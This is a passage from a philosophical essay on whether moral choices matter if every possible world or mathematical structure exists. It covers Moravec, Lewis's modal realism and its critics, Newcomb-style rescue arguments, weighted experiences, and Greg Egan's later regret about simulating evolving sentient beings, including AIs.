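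Moravec accepts much of this argument. He thinks a simulation only lets us look at a world that exists regardless, so people who create a realistic simulation full of individuals in agony "are not necessarily more wicked" than novelists who write unhappy characters. He says the same of "secure physical enclosures", which seems to include a locked cell holding a human prisoner, as long as nothing gets out and everyone can forget what happened there.

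Moravec leaves some reasons for restraint, but none concerns the victims. Watching cruelty may warp the viewers, and tortured minds might escape into data networks or physical bodies and haunt the rest of us. More generally, physical actions have consequences that spread irreversibly, whereas a reader can mostly undo a cruel choice in an interactive book by forgetting it. He concludes that mistreating real people is worse than mistreating fictional ones only because it is more likely to have bad consequences in our own future.

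But a future full of vengeful escaped minds also exists anyway, with versions of us in it. Moravec answers that each of us follows a single path through the possible worlds and has to live in the world we select. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to care about what happens on your own path, even though the alternatives are equally real. If so, it is hard to see why you should care only about yourself, since the prisoner in the cell is on that path too.

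The forum post *The mathematical universe: the map that is the territory* treats torturing a thousand identical simulations as no different from torturing one or none, provided that our world doesn't influence the simulation after setting its initial conditions. If the two worlds influence each other, then on this view they are parts of one structure, and we should care about the people inside. Oddly, this implies that someone could design a simulated torture chamber, start it and watch without doing wrong, but would acquire obligations by intervening to help.

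Doubt about the metaphysics is a better reason not to run the simulation. Running it may create suffering if Moravec is wrong, and leaving the computer off does the victims no harm even if he is right. Even someone who is 90% sure of his view should hesitate to simulate the torture of a thousand people, because a 10% chance of creating a thousand victims is still terrible.

### Lewis's other worlds

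Philosophers had already discussed indifference in connection with David Lewis's modal realism, the view that every possible world exists. Nautilus' *Evil Triumphs in These Multiverses and God Is Powerless* compares modal realism with Tegmark's view. Lewis's worlds are concrete universes, unlike Tegmark's abstract structures, and have no connection to ours in space or time. For Lewis, "actual" works like "here", so the inhabitants of each world correctly call their own world actual.

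Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, objected that this conflicts with our values. We don't think it is bad that evils occur in merely possible worlds, but we strongly disapprove of making them actual. Adams thinks this reflects a belief that being actual is special in itself, not only from the point of view of those who live in the actual world. If Lewis is right, the evils we prevent here occur elsewhere, and Adams doubts that Lewis can satisfactorily explain what is wrong with causing them here.

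In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis (1986) replied that our aims are "egocentric". Someone who wants to live wants their own survival, rather than survival somewhere or other. A good person wants to avoid causing evil, and evils in other worlds "aren't your evils". Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that egocentric aims in this sense include concern for your family, country or whole planet. Lewis accepted that the objection works against utilitarians who want to maximise the total good regardless of where it is or who enjoys it, but this didn't trouble him because he wasn't one.

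This reply fits ordinary morality well. A father who pulls his daughter out of a pond is trying to save her, not to improve the sum of all worlds. Tegmark can use the reply too, since the mathematical structures in his theory don't affect one another.

This reply works less well for the dust theory. Lewis held that each person exists in only one world, and that other worlds contain only "counterparts" who resemble them. Pruss (2001), in *Possible Worlds*, points out that the reply is much weaker if the same person exists in several worlds, because by refraining from murder in one world you ensure that you commit it in another. In the dust, a single state can belong to many orderings, so Durham may have many futures, all equally his. Pruss (2021) raises the same difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If a person continues into every branch, she will act well in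 some and badly in others, whatever she decides.

### When the numbers matter

Pruss accepts that Lewis can explain why you shouldn't commit murder, since that duty applies to each person individually. But some actions seem good only because of their results. Suppose a stranger is about to give $1,000 to a charity that will save five lives. You know of another charity, in a different country, that would save ten. The stranger gives to whichever charity he heard of last and ignores figures. It would be good to mention the second charity, although this wouldn't make the stranger any more virtuous and you have no ties to either country. Pruss thinks this would be good only because five more people would live, but on Lewis's view the number of survivors across all worlds would be the same either way.

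Lewis could answer that five more people would live in our world. Pruss calls this parochial, because strangers in equal need matter equally wherever they are. His objection seems too quick, since a doctor can choose to treat only the patients in her own hospital without thinking that other patients matter less. But the comparison leaves out part of the problem, because treating her patients doesn't guarantee that similar patients elsewhere go untreated.

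Pruss isolates this part of the problem by imagining a world in which the only free choice ever made is whether you put your finger in a light socket. Exactly two worlds have the same laws and starting conditions, and in one of them somebody gets a painful shock. If you take the shock, your counterpart escapes it, so an act that would normally be crazy looks heroic. Pruss adds that on Lewis's own theory of causation, you would even have caused your counterpart's escape.

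Cresswell (2005) argues in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* that the objection misunderstands modal realism. Lewis analyses "I could have saved the child" as "my counterpart saves the child". Cresswell therefore says that the counterpart's rescue doesn't excuse you, since you are to blame precisely because you could have done the same.

He contrasts this with a case from Mark Heller. Roz can save a drowning child on Earth, and Lisa can save one on a distant planet. Linked electrons in their brains ensure that exactly one of them will choose to help. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear duty to save the child in front of her. Cresswell agrees that other worlds would have the moral consequences Heller describes if they were further parts of actuality, like the distant planet, but he denies that Lewis's worlds are. Tegmark can't easily say the same, because he takes his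 other structures to be physically real and doesn't introduce them to explain what "could have" means.

Cresswell has another suggestion that Tegmark can use. On one account of obligation, you should save the child if some world open to you where you do is better than any where you don't. This compares worlds one at a time, so the number of worlds that exist doesn't affect what you should do. Accepting this account also means giving up the idea that the total across all worlds is what matters.

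### Rescue as a Newcomb problem

In *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, Hill (2022) argues that a rescue does change the total. In Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000 and another contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A perfectly reliable predictor has already put the million in the second box if she expects you to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Lewis would take both, because your choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, and taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever the second contains.

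Hill applies the same reasoning to the drowning child. You have no influence over what your counterpart does, so there are two cases to consider:

| | Your counterpart saves a child | Your counterpart lets a child die |
|---|---|---|
| You save the child | Two live | One lives |
| You let the child die | One lives | None live |

If you act, one more child lives, whatever your counterpart does. But modal realism seems to rule out two of the four outcomes, those where both children live or both die, because your counterpart always does the opposite of what you do. If both children lived, the collection of worlds would be different, and Lewis thinks it couldn't be. Hill responds by considering impossible worlds, which represent ways things couldn't be. He argues that in the impossible world most like ours where you save the child, your counterpart acts just as before.

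This may work within Lewis's system, but it is less convincing within Tegmark's. Asking what the collection of all structures would contain if you acted differently is like asking what else would be true if seven were even. Hill is also undecided about whether to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he offers the argument only to people who share Lewis's view of that problem.

### Can an act change the weight of an experience?

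Another reply is that existence comes in degrees, so even if both children exist, your choice may affect how much rescue and how much drowning there is. Bostrom discusses a similar problem for an infinite universe, in which every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. If two brains in identical states shared a single experience, we could never cause any new pain or pleasure. Bostrom finds this unacceptable and concludes that each duplicate brain adds another experience. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), he argues that some computers with unreliable parts could produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

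Bruno Marchal (2008) calls Bostrom's argument "wishful thinking", since a theory isn't false just because it would make ethics pointless. He instead thinks ethics still has a point because some histories are rare and others common relative to a person's present state. He adds that showing this requires first explaining why our experience is orderly.

Suppose that weights like those based on complexity provide the explanation. If structure s has weight w(s), and experience e occurs n(e, s) times in it, the total weight of that experience could be

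W(e) = Σ w(s) × n(e, s),

where the sum covers all structures. (If some structures contain infinitely many copies, n would have to be a proportion or something similar.) But w(s) depends on how long the structure's description is, and n(e, s) on what the structure contains. Both are mathematical facts, so nothing you do can change W(e). Adding weights to a fixed collection only gives it a fixed weighted total.

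To allow for choice, a defender has to say that your decision settles some of these mathematical facts. A comment on the forum post suggests something like this, that an agent controls every possibility defined in terms of that agent. Suppose that minds exactly like yours stand beside ponds where children are drowning, in structures with a combined weight of 1. In 99% of these structures by weight, ordinary laws determine what the mind does next. In the other 1%, the laws have arbitrary exceptions, and half of the children survive whatever the mind decides. Both outcomes exist either way, but the surviving children have a weight of 0.995 if minds like yours decide to wade in and 0.005 if they decide to walk on.

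This reply is the most promising way to save the idea that we should reduce the total amount of suffering. It has to assume that orderly worlds have most of the weight and that your decision counts as settling what other minds like yours do. It appeals to people who would take only the second box in Newcomb's problem. People who would take both will reject the assumption about other minds, because you don't cause those minds to do anything, so Hill's reply will appeal to them more.

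It also has to assume that weight matters morally. A toothache in a world with little weight presumably hurts as much as one anywhere else, and it would be strange to care far less about somebody because the laws of their world are slightly longer. *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil* reports philosopher of religion Emily Qureshi-Hurst's view that some evils are so horrendous that no amount of good can outweigh them. Those evils exist in the quantum multiverse even if the worlds containing them have little weight.

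### Egan's regret

Readers have asked Egan why characters who believe the dust theory should care about reaching their goals, since versions of them will go through the same events regardless. He answers that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he "chose the more interesting story". He is probably right about how people would react, but this doesn't tell us whether those who keep pursuing their goals are being reasonable.

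Egan's biggest regret about the novel is its uncritical treatment of the plan to let intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse. Some years after publishing the book, he decided that anyone who really did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". Evolving intelligent beings from micro-organisms would involve billions of sentient creatures struggling and dying. Our own ancestors went through this, but he says that gives us no right to inflict it on anyone else.

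On the pure dust theory, those creatures exist whether or not Maria designs their planet, so she adds nothing to their suffering. Egan isn't contradicting himself, because he doesn't take the theory very seriously and calls his regret "quite separate" from its problems. Someone who does believe the theory could still condemn Maria and Durham on Lewis's grounds, for causing evil. But the computer on Earth runs only the first moments of Elysium. Nearly all of the evolution happens after the computer stops, when no physical process connects the launch to the creatures' pain.

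A believer could reply that causation is only correlation, as in Egan's premise, and that under Elysium's rules the later states follow from the launch. But those states follow just as well from a written description of the starting state. Writing the description and putting it in a drawer would then seem as bad as running it, which is hard to believe.

Egan also applies his point to artificial intelligence. He doesn't object to evolving simple specialised programs, but thinks it would be "an abomination" to breed, assess and kill millions of sentient ones. An AI created that way, he says, "would have every right to despise its creators". This case is easier to condemn than Maria's planet, even if you believe all the programs exist in the dust anyway. The breeders' own computers would run all of them, so Lewis's reply applies directly. Müller's theory might imply that deleting a program doesn't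 end its experience, but the breeders would still be responsible for whatever it suffered while they ran it.
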